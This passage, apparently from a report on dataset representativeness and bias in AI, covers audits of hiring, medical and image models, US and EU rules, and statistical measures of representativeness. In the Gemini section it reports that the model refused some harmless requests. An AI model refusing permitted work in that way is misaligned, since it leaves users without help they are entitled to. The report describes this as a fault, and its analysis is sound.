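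In those disguised rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a position. That is roughly twice the largest effect of race on the same rankings, though the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error. Employers who worry about the effect of names should therefore also shuffle the order in which they list candidates.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring answer to a different question in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and had five models, most of them older, estimate each candidate's salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by between 0.98 and 2.82 per cent. When GPT-4o-mini was given the role of an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

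The CVs also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in those terms. When the researchers gave both versions of 300 CVs the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The rest came from the adjectives and similar phrases, which a tool that deletes names would leave in place.

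A model could thus invite more women to interviews and still suggest lower pay for them. Telling a model to be fair does not reliably prevent bias. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the researchers added realistic context. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

### Tests of medical advice

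In the medical part of their audit, Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear effect of patients' names on decisions to escalate an emergency case. They could not rule out a modest penalty, because their rankings of patients were less precise than their rankings of job applicants.

A larger study, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), found substantial differences when it stated patients' characteristics outright. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details and either no label or one of 31 social labels. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as doctors considered justified. They recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labelled as having a high income.

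The two studies used different models and measured different decisions, but the way they signalled identity may also matter. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of six model families, cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts. Different signals of the same group changed the models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped, and the size and direction of the measured bias depended on the signal. A hospital that tests a model only with names therefore learns little about how it responds to patients who mention their housing, income or sexuality.

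### Pictures of people at work

Judging a model's pictures of "a nurse" requires a reference for what share of the nurses should be men. In hiring and triage, an auditor can require that two identical applicants or patients receive the same answer. That standard does not apply to the pictures, because the nurses in them are not real people.

Researchers met this problem with search engines before image generators existed. In 2015 Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson compared image search results for 45 occupations with American employment figures. Women made up 11 per cent of the people in pictures of chief executives, but 27 per cent of actual chief executives. Across occupations, though, the results exaggerated stereotypes only slightly. They also found that manipulated search results shifted people's estimates of how many women worked in an occupation. Pictures that reflect the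 workforce thus help keep people's expectations as they are, and a critic may want pictures that change them.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) describes two 2023 studies of early image generators. Bianchi and colleagues found that occupational prompts produced images that reflected historical stereotypes rather than the current workforce. Luccioni and colleagues tested about 150 occupations and found that the images showed mostly men and mostly White people.

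Generators can exaggerate a pattern that their training data represent accurately. If 60 per cent of the people in an occupation are men and a generator always draws the most likely person, all its pictures of people in that occupation will show men. The fault appears only across many requests, because no single picture is wrong.

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial image generators on 75 occupations in July and August 2025. The table compares the share of men in the pictures with men's share of the workforce.

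| Occupations | Men in pictures | Men in US workforce | Men in world workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% | 84.5% |
| Not stereotyped | 68.3% | 49.8% | 52.8% |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% | 19.7% |

Contreras concludes that the image generators amplify stereotypes, and in male-dominated occupations they do. In female-dominated occupations, however, the pictures weaken the stereotype slightly because they contain a few more men than the actual workforce, though still far fewer than an equal split would require. The overall share of men ranged from 46.7 per cent with Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3 per cent with Recraft V3, so developers evidently have some control over it. Contreras works for the company that makes the test and used language models to look up the employment figures.

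Even a developer who decides to match the American workforce must choose which occupations to count. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of freely available image generators. Women appeared in 8 to 20 per cent of the pictures of a "cleaner". In the American workforce, women are about 29 per cent of janitors and building cleaners, 89 per cent of maids and housekeepers, and 46 per cent of the two groups combined. The shortfall is therefore 9 to 21 percentage points if "cleaner" means janitors and building cleaners, 69 to 81 if it means maids and housekeepers, and 26 to 38 if it means both.

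The versions did not improve steadily. Women's share of the pictures averaged 27 percentage points below their share of the workforce in the oldest version, 31 in the third and 20 in the newest, SD 3 Medium. Software classified the faces, and one researcher checked only 50 pictures by hand. Classification errors could shift these figures, but they would have to be very large to explain why more than three quarters of all the pictures showed men.

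Asking an image model for diversity can replace one uniform result with another. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), Google's Imagen 4 drew only White chief executives until the researchers added an instruction to vary the people, and then it drew none. The share of women among its software engineers rose from 0 to 90 per cent. These percentages appear to come from only about ten pictures per occupation, but the change is too large to be chance.

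### The Gemini episode

Google had already run into this problem publicly in February 2024, when it let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. Within weeks, users were sharing its images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. People were also angry about Gemini's apparent refusal to draw White people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google paused the feature (Morris, 2024).

Prabhakar Raghavan, then the senior vice-president responsible, explained the fault in a company blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but the tuning failed to account for requests that clearly should not show a range. Separately, the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

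A range of people was a reasonable target for one of Raghavan's examples, a picture of football players, since the person asking might be in Lagos or Lima. For German soldiers in 1943, the right reference population is the people who served in that army. A user who asks for "a Black teacher" or "a white veterinarian" has already specified the person's race. Gemini failed because it aimed for a range of people in requests of the second and third kinds.

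Without the tuning, the generator would not have produced images of Black Nazis, but its chief executives would still have been uniformly White. The episode is therefore evidence against using a single target for every request, whether that target is diversity or the makeup of the training data. It also shows that training data may be a poor guide to a product's output, since Google added the tuning to an existing image model.

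### The US order on federal purchases

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July, cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Trump blamed training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy, and counted "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of DEI. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires historical accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

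This requirement that outputs match the facts is an alternative to the normative targets that some developers adopt. It settles the case of the Vikings. It doesn't settle the case of the cleaner, where several accurate figures compete, or that of an unspecified chief executive, where a White man and a Black woman are both possible and neither is false, because requiring accuracy does not determine which reference population to use.

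Critics disagree about how serious this gap is. *Evaluating the "Woke AI" Executive Order* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that complete neutrality is a fantasy because every choice of data and feedback builds in values. It still defends a weaker form of neutrality, in which a model should not volunteer firm positions on contested issues. It also considers the order probably constitutional because it covers only what the government buys. The R Street Institute, a think tank, calls neutrality and fairness worthy goals but objects that they do not translate into policies officials can easily enforce.

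In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a summary of the model, system or data. An agency may also ask for the results of bias tests, but OMB does not prescribe any tests. Hickok (2026) complains in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors can in effect assess themselves, that they need not disclose where their data come from, and that agencies must amend existing contracts only where practicable.

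By October 2026 agencies were applying the order in different ways. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, dropped the ban on partisan judgements from its standard contract clause after industry objected. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and that the government may run its own tests for bias. The Pentagon kept closer to the order, and its guidance of 20 October gives buyers template language for enforcing both principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

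### Building a recruitment tool on someone else's model

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on the problem facing a firm that builds a CV-screening tool on a closed model. Under the EU AI Act, the firm that sells the tool must show that it meets the rules for high-risk systems, including those on data. But the model's developer has to give that firm only a general description of the model and its data. Regulators can obtain more detail. The firm can try to negotiate for the rest, but the developer may cite trade secrets.

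The firm can infer a little about the data from outside. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated the mix of languages in several models' training data by having each model generate 100,000 pieces of text and measuring the mix in the output. It checked the method against Llama 2, one of the few models with a published breakdown. The firm could use such an estimate to learn that a model was probably trained on little Hungarian text, but not whether that text included any CVs.

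For most purposes, the firm has to test the finished tool instead of inspecting its training data. It can take CVs from its own customers' applicants and make matched versions with different names. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an Amazon recruiting tool that learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", so the test should also vary clubs, colleges and career breaks. Punzi and colleagues also suggest deleting one item at a time to see how much it affects the score. Based on the audits of hiring models, the firm should also test every output its customers will use, in the format they will use, and plant a known disparity to confirm that the test can detect it.

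The number of pairs determines how small a gap the firm can detect. If *d* is the share of pairs in which the two versions receive different decisions and *n* is the number of pairs, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*d*/*n*)

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, *d* was 5.8 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo, and their 24,024 pairs gave a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. A firm with 500 pairs would have a margin of 2.1 points, about as large as the bias they found, and could easily miss a bias of that size.

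Matched pairs also miss errors that don't depend on the applicant's name. A tool may treat Anna and Ahmed identically on the same CV and still underrate everyone with a foreign degree, because the model's training data contained little about foreign universities. To detect such errors, the firm needs real applications from the people employers will use the tool to assess, and trustworthy evidence of who was suitable. Past hiring decisions don't provide that evidence, for the same reasons that past admissions decisions were poor labels at St George's.

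Finally, the results hold only for the version that the firm tested. The developer of the underlying model can change it at any time, and the three OpenAI models in the table show how much the gap can change between releases. Punzi and colleagues therefore recommend version control and continued monitoring of scores. A contract that fixes the model version, or at least requires notice of changes, allows the firm to repeat its tests before it uses a new version to make decisions.

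## How is representativeness measured?

A firm that tests its recruitment tool on real applications still has to show that those applications resemble the ones its customers will receive. An analyst measures reflection by calculating how much a dataset differs from a reference population, and coverage by examining the variety within the dataset itself or counting the records in each group.

### One population, three samples

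Suppose half of a hospital's patients are aged 18 to 39, 30 per cent are 40 to 59, 15 per cent are 60 to 79, and 5 per cent are 80 or over. Three developers collect 100 records each. The first matches the hospital's age proportions, the second takes 25 patients from each age band, and the third takes whoever answers an online advertisement.

| | Proportional sample | Equal sample | Online sample |
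|---|---|---|---|
| Records in each age band | 50, 30, 15, 5 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 80, 15, 5, 0 |
| Ratio of shares, 80 or over | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 0.75 bands | 0.50 bands |
| Entropy | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.61 |

The ratio of shares is a group's share of the data divided by its share of the reference population, *q_g*/*p_g*. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. The ratio is easy to explain, but it gives a separate number for every group.

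The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance gives one number for any feature with a natural order, such as age. If *F*(*x*) is the share of people at or below the value *x*, the distance is the largest difference between the data and the reference population:

*D* = max |*F*_data(*x*) − *F*_ref(*x*)|

In the hospital, 80 per cent of patients are under 60, compared with 50 per cent in the equal sample, so the distance between the two is 0.30.

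The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far apart the mismatched people are. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare it to the work needed to turn one pile of earth into another. For a single feature divided into equal bands, it is the sum of the differences at every boundary between bands:

*W* = Σ |*F*_data − *F*_ref|

For the equal sample, the sum is 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.75, so records would have to move an average of three quarters of an age band to match the hospital's age distribution.

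Entropy measures coverage by how evenly the records are spread over the groups:

*H* = −Σ *q_g* ln *q_g*

It is zero if all the records come from one group, and with four groups it cannot exceed ln 4, or about 1.39.

The proportional sample matches the hospital perfectly but has only five patients aged 80 or over. The equal sample has the highest possible entropy but the largest Wasserstein distance from the hospital. The online sample has no patients aged 80 or over, yet its Wasserstein distance is smaller than the equal sample's and its Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the same.

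Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found the same conflict in their Californian census data. The entropy of the nine race categories was 1.18 in the reflection sample and 1.82 in the first coverage sample, out of a possible 2.20. For weekly working hours, the Wasserstein distance from the full data was 0.07 in the reflection sample and 3.71 in the coverage sample. They also report this distance for race, but race categories have no natural order, so any result above zero depends on the numbers assigned to them.

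Every measure of reflection requires knowing the makeup of the reference population. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* makes this point about tissue images. A laboratory that does not know the ages of its future patients cannot calculate how much the ages in a test set differ from theirs.

### Several features at once

A sample can match a population on each feature separately and still include no one from groups that make up half of that population. Suppose a population is half men and half women, and half of each sex is under 40. A sample of 50 men under 40 and 50 women over 40 has the right shares of men and of people under 40, but it includes no women under 40 and no men over 40.

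The maximum mean discrepancy, which Arthur Gretton and colleagues described in 2012, compares whole records instead of single features. The analyst chooses a function *k* that scores how similar two people are, then calculates

MMD² = average *k* within the data + average *k* within the reference − 2 × average *k* between them

Let *k* be 1 for two people of the same sex and age group and 0 otherwise. The average of *k* is 0.5 for pairs within the sample of young men and older women, 0.25 for pairs within the population, and 0.25 for pairs with one person from each. The result is 0.5 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25, whereas a perfect match would give zero. The result depends on the choice of *k*, which determines whether a man and a woman of the same age count as nearly alike or completely different. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard add that such comparisons generally take a lot of computing on large datasets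 with many features.

Geometric diversity is a measure of coverage for whole records. It treats each record as an arrow and calculates the volume that the arrows span:

*G* = √det(*D*ᵀ*D*)

*D* is a table with one column per record, and det is the determinant, which here gives the squared volume. Two people with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) span an area of 1, while two near-duplicates, (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), span an area of 0.1. The measure is suitable for comparing samples of the same size, but it doesn't show how much of the population a sample covers.

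A high diversity score does not guarantee similar results for different groups. In the Californian experiment, the second coverage method selected records for geometric diversity and scored about seven times as high on that measure as the first method. It also had slightly higher entropy for race, but it narrowed the gap in predicted incomes between White people and Native Americans less than the first method did. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also cite a 2016 study in which choosing geometrically diverse pictures did not necessarily improve the balance of men and women, because the measure can rate pictures of men and women as similar.

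### Combinations with too few records

Entropy calculated for sex and for ethnicity separately can miss a shortage of women in one ethnic group. A developer can look for such gaps by counting the people in each combination of attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. Abolfazl Asudeh, Zhongjun Jin and H. V. Jagadish published a faster search method in 2019.

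The developer first chooses a minimum number of records for each combination of characteristics, say 30. The program starts with single characteristics and adds others one at a time. If the data include 300 women and 60 people from group C, but only 24 women from group C, the last combination is a gap. Any subdivision of it, such as women over 65 from group C, also has at most 24 records, so the program doesn't need to check it. The program reports only the broadest gaps, which gives the developer a short list of the kinds of people to look for.

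A test set can include many people with each of several characteristics but few with all of them. Suppose a test set has 2,000 patients, of whom 10 per cent belong to group B, half are women, 15 per cent are over 65 and 10 per cent have the disease, and these characteristics are unrelated. It would include 200 patients from group B, of whom 100 would be women. About 15 of those women would be over 65, and only one or two of them would have the disease, too few to estimate a true positive rate for the subgroup.

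Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard limited this problem by using only three age bands, which left an average of about 47 Native Americans in their reflection sample for each combination of sex and age band. Broader bands put more people in each combination but hide differences within the bands.

### Why size does not cure selection

Developers sometimes answer doubts about who is in a dataset by pointing to how large it is. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows exactly when that answer fails. Let *R* be 1 for each person in the data and 0 for everyone else, and let *G* be the quantity of interest. If the data contain a fraction *f* of the population, then

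average in the data − average in the population = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

The first factor, *ρ*, is the correlation between being in the data and the quantity of interest. The second depends only on the fraction of the population in the data. The third, *σ*, is the standard deviation of that quantity in the population.

The proof starts from the average of *G* in the data, which equals the population average of *R* × *G* divided by *f*, the population average of *R*. Subtracting the population average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*. That covariance is *ρ* × √(*f*(1 − *f*)) × *σ*, and dividing it by *f* gives the formula. The result holds for any dataset with correctly recorded values, whatever the collection method.

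Random sampling typically keeps the size of *ρ* to about 1/√*N* for a population of *N* people. From a survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated *ρ* at about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump. In an electorate of 230 million, this is about 75 times the size that random sampling would typically produce. If 1 per cent of the electorate had answered with the same *ρ*, the error would have been about 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. Those 2.3 million self-selected answers would have been about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people.

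Meng began by asking whether to trust a large administrative dataset more than a small survey. Suppose a hospital network has records for 80 per cent of a region's million residents, and a survey has a perfect random sample of 5 per cent. By the formula, the hospital records are better for estimating an average only if *ρ* is below about 0.009 in absolute value. Nobody can calculate *ρ* without a reliable outside figure for the population average, so the hospital network may not know which source is better.

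*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with official counts of US adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. These counts provided a rare outside check on the surveys' estimates.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
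| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Its conventional margin of error was too small to see on a graph because it accounts for chance variation but not selection bias. The Axios-Ipsos survey's margins were much wider and included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

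The surveys used different recruitment methods. Facebook invited its active users, and the Census Bureau contacted households for which it had an email address or mobile number. Ipsos recruited its panel from a list of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. After weighting, people with no more than a high school education made up 21 per cent of a Facebook sample from late March, compared with 39 per cent of American adults.

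Weighting by education would have helped Facebook, but the Census Bureau's survey shows the limits of this correction. The Bureau weighted its responses by education, age, sex, race and ethnicity. On the four education levels that Bradley and colleagues list, the survey's weighted Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the population was about 0.02, against 0.18 for Facebook. Its estimates for individual states were still 9 points too high in March. The people who answered must have differed from those who did not in ways the weights did not capture.

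Because official vaccination counts also contain errors, Bradley and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming that the counts were wrong by 5 or 10 per cent. Vaccination surveys in other countries were also inaccurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports an average error of 37 per cent for an Indian online survey with a median of 25,000 responses, and 14 per cent for a designed survey with 2,700. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with official rates and found a median error of 9.8 percentage points.

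Meng's formula also applies to tests of AI systems, because a model's accuracy is an average in which each person counts as 1 if the model is right about them and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model is right about 85 per cent of a million people, and its developer tests it on 10,000 of them. If the people it is right about are slightly more likely to be among those tested, with *ρ* at 0.02, the measured accuracy will be about 92 per cent. The conventional margin of error would be about half a point, far smaller than the actual error of about seven points.

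### How many cases does a group's test need?

Even with perfectly random selection, a small group can leave its test result very uncertain. If a test set contains *m* truly positive cases from a group and the model finds a share *t* of them, the margin of error for the true positive rate is about

1.96 × √(*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*)

With 50 cases and a rate of 80 per cent, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 91 per cent. The margin for the gap between two such groups is wider, about 16 points, because the uncertainties combine. A measured gap of 10 points would then be consistent with a true gap of zero or of 25 points.

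The next table is for a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population. One in ten people in the group has the disease, and the model finds 80 per cent of those cases.

| Margin of error wanted | Positive cases needed | Records needed from the group | Size of a proportional test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 points | 50 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 49,200 |
| 3 points | 683 | 6,830 | 136,600 |

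To get a margin of error of 5 points for the small group, a developer can collect 49,200 records in proportion to the population, or sample 2,460 at random from the small group and add a separate sample of everyone else. Few developers can collect 49,200 records, so testing by group usually requires oversampling. To estimate accuracy for the whole population, the developer weights each group's results by its true share.

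Standard research datasets are often too small for this kind of test. Ceccon and colleagues used one with 1,000 German credit applicants, 19 per cent of them aged 25 or under. The test set was a tenth of the records, so it would have contained about 19 young applicants, about 11 of them good credit risks. Over ten runs, the gap in true positive rate between younger and older applicants averaged 7 percentage points with a standard deviation of 13, so the experiment can hardly show whether the model treated young people worse.

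Ceccon and colleagues found that adding records from disadvantaged groups to the training data often made little difference in their experiments. They therefore recommend using scarce, carefully labelled records from these groups for testing first.

### Missing and inferred attributes

An analyst must know who belongs to a group to oversample it. Ramineni and colleagues note that organisations often lack this information partly because data protection rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, heavily restrict the collection and use of attributes such as race.

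One way to handle records that lack the attribute is to drop them. This is safe only if the people who remain resemble those who were dropped, but information is often missing for a reason. For example, a doctor may not order a blood test for a patient who seems well.

Another response is to infer the attribute, perhaps from a surname or photograph. Errors in the inference usually make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a tenth of the people with a disease belong to group B and the rest to group A, and a model finds 60 per cent of cases in group B and 80 per cent in group A. If software guesses people's group correctly 80 per cent of the time in both groups, most of the people it assigns to group B really belong to group A, because group A is so much larger. The measured gap would then be smaller than the true gap of 20 percentage points.

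| | Members who really belong to B | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to A | 3% | 79.5% |
| Assigned to B | 31% | 73.8% |

The 20-point gap shrinks to less than 6 points, assuming the software's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If surname software mostly misses members of group B who have common majority surnames, and a hiring model also treats those people better, the measured gap could be too large instead.

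### Categories that change

Even when everyone's attributes are recorded, the results depend on how researchers divide people into groups. Dermatologists often use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type 1, the lightest skin, to type 6, the darkest. It was designed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, not its colour. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru counted types 4 to 6 as darker skin. Ceccon and colleagues counted only types 5 and 6 as dark, so type 4 skin is dark in one study and light in the other.

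Merging categories can also raise a diversity score without adding any records. Suppose a dataset is 60 per cent White, with four other groups at 20, 10, 8 and 2 per cent. Its entropy is 71 per cent of the maximum for five groups. If an analyst merges the four smaller groups into "non-White", the entropy rises to 97 per cent of the maximum for two groups, and the group that makes up 2 per cent of the data no longer appears in the report.

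Official categories also change over time. The US Census Bureau counted 9 million people of two or more races in 2010 and 33.8 million in 2020, and attributed the increase largely to changes in how it asked the question and coded the answers. A dataset that matched the 2010 figures could seem to under-represent multiracial people when compared against the 2020 figures, even if the way people described themselves had hardly changed.

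A developer can reduce errors from poorly chosen categories by keeping the most detailed categories available, recording who assigned them, and repeating the calculation with different groupings. A result that holds for only one grouping needs further investigation.

### The Data Bias Profile

Measures of reflection and coverage describe which people are in a dataset, but not whether their labels are fair or whether other features reveal their group. Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile of three numbers, including proxy strength, which they measured in experiments with deliberately altered data.

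Another measure is the representation difference, which is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. In one set of skin images, it is 86% − 14%, or 72 percentage points. A value of zero means only that the two groups are the same size in the data, so a developer has to compare the value with that of the reference population to judge representativeness.

The remaining number, the separation difference, is meant to detect biased labels. The developer trains a model on the dataset and averages two comparisons:

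- The AUC in the advantaged group minus the AUC in the disadvantaged group.
- The chance that the model ranks a random positive case from the advantaged group above a random negative one from the disadvantaged group, minus the same chance with the groups reversed.

If the first comparison gives 0.88 − 0.84 = 0.04 and the second gives 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12, the separation difference is 0.08. Wrongly changing some of a group's positive labels to negative makes its positive and negative cases harder to tell apart, which should raise the separation difference.

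Ceccon and colleagues tested the profile by adding one fault at a time to the data. In nearly every dataset, each number in the profile changed when its own fault was added and stayed fairly stable under the others. The main exception was the reoffending data, where changing the labels hardly affected the separation difference. The profile also helped to predict which remedy would work. Removing the strongest proxy for marital status greatly reduced unfairness in the income data, where such proxies were strong, but removing a proxy for race did almost nothing in the employment data, where the proxies were weak.

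The profile has no thresholds for deciding when a number is too high, and it handles only two groups at a time. Ceccon and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. The separation difference could entirely miss a consistent bias, such as the use of cost as a stand-in for illness in Obermeyer's hospital data, because a model can predict the biased label equally well for both groups.

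### The Johns Hopkins–FDA tool

A model trained on the right mix of patients can still learn to recognise the clinic instead of the disease. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of skin images from two clinics, one of which treated many more patients at high risk of cancer. The clinics used different cameras, and one often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A model could learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer.

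Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, built a tool called G-AUDIT to find such associations before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *npj Digital Medicine* published the work in July 2026. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool scores each recorded attribute on two measures.

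Utility is how much knowing the attribute *A* reduces uncertainty about the label *Y*:

utility = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

Here *H* is entropy, and *H*(*Y* | *A*) is the entropy that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose half of all images show cancer, but the share is 80 per cent at one clinic and 20 per cent at the other. Knowing the clinic reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the clinic's utility is 0.28 before the tool adjusts for chance and for the number of categories.

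Detectability measures how well a separate model can predict the attribute from the image, text or other input. If the disease affects the image, the researchers train this model separately on healthy and ill patients, so that it can't use signs of the disease to predict the clinic. An attribute that scores high on both measures may act as a shortcut for a diagnostic model.

The table shows some of the results for a public collection of 25,331 skin images, after the researchers excluded images with missing attributes.

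| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image height are probably proxies for the camera or clinic. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, but the model could still infer the original height. To estimate the possible harm, they added an artificial mark that was as informative about the label as these attributes. They then reversed the mark's connection with the disease in the test images. In this worst case, the diagnostic model's AUC fell by about 0.2.

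The tool produced a similar warning for doctors' notes. In two of three tasks that involved finding stigmatising language, medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. Some groups could still get worse results, because patients can differ greatly between specialties. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95 per cent of the paediatric patients were Black.

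G-AUDIT does not measure coverage. Skin colour can have a utility near zero because it is unrelated to the diagnosis, or because the collection has so few dark-skinned patients that the attribute hardly varies. A clinician also has to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a shortcut or a real sign of disease. In intensive care records, for example, the use of certain drugs was highly detectable, but it may indicate how ill the patient was.

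Other detectors can raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for medical images, compared 12 methods on artificial data. Three of them reported a shortcut when there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed these false alarms, but it would also miss the weakest shortcut that the researchers had planted, which only five methods detected.

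## What must developers show about their data, and how do they document it?

Developers can measure reflection and coverage, but they need a separate standard to judge whether the results are good enough. In the European Union, the legal standard is Article 10 of the AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks. Article 10 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit, education and welfare. Its duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market. An organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a bank, is a deployer.

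### "Sufficiently representative"

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the people or groups on whom deployers will use the system. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires.

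The Act does not define "representative", and its wording fits several of the meanings that researchers give the word.

| Meaning | Support in Article 10 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection of the target population | Statistical properties for the people concerned | How close the match must be |
| Coverage | Statistical properties for "groups of persons" | How many records each group needs |
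| No distortion by selective forces | Duties concerning the origin of the data and gaps in them | Whether known selection chances are ever necessary |
| Miniature of the whole society | None, unless the system is for the whole society | – |
| Normative target | Duty to mitigate certain biases | What the data should look like instead |

A provider could defend a proportional sample by pointing to the make-up of the population, or a sample with equal numbers from each group by pointing to the needs of the smallest group. A sample that matches the whole country would be harder to defend if only one region's hospitals will use the system. Providers can also meet the requirements by combining datasets, for instance by adding local records to a national collection.

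Some of the most useful duties have little to do with each group's share of the data. Providers must formulate their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The maker of the American care-management algorithm would have had to state that it used cost of care as a measure of need, and a reviewer could then have questioned that assumption. Providers' practices must also cover labelling, the origin of the data and any gaps that prevent compliance. If a high-risk system does not involve training a model, these requirements apply only to its test data.

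### Historical bias and feedback

Data that accurately record an unfair world contain no errors in the ordinary sense and may represent the target population very well. To address this, Article 10 separately requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take appropriate measures against any they find.

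Recital 67 is more explicit than Article 10, although recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it without imposing duties of their own. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* names historical data as a source of bias and warns that a system's results can "perpetuate and amplify existing discrimination". It also says that labels should be relevant and sufficiently representative, whereas Article 10 lists labelling only among the practices that providers must manage.

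A bank whose officers approved 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another would therefore have to investigate why. If the cause was unlawful discrimination, the bank would have to act, but Article 10 does not settle whether it should reweight the records, raise the second group's approval rate to match the first's, or train on repayment instead of the officers' decisions. It is also unclear whether records still count as free of errors after a developer deliberately changes their labels.

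The duty to examine bias applies especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as they do in lending. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15 of the Act also requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible.

### Article 4a and sensitive data

To look for bias against an ethnic group, a provider has to know who belongs to it, and the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of that information. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026. The package deleted Article 10(5) and put a broader exception in a new Article 4a.

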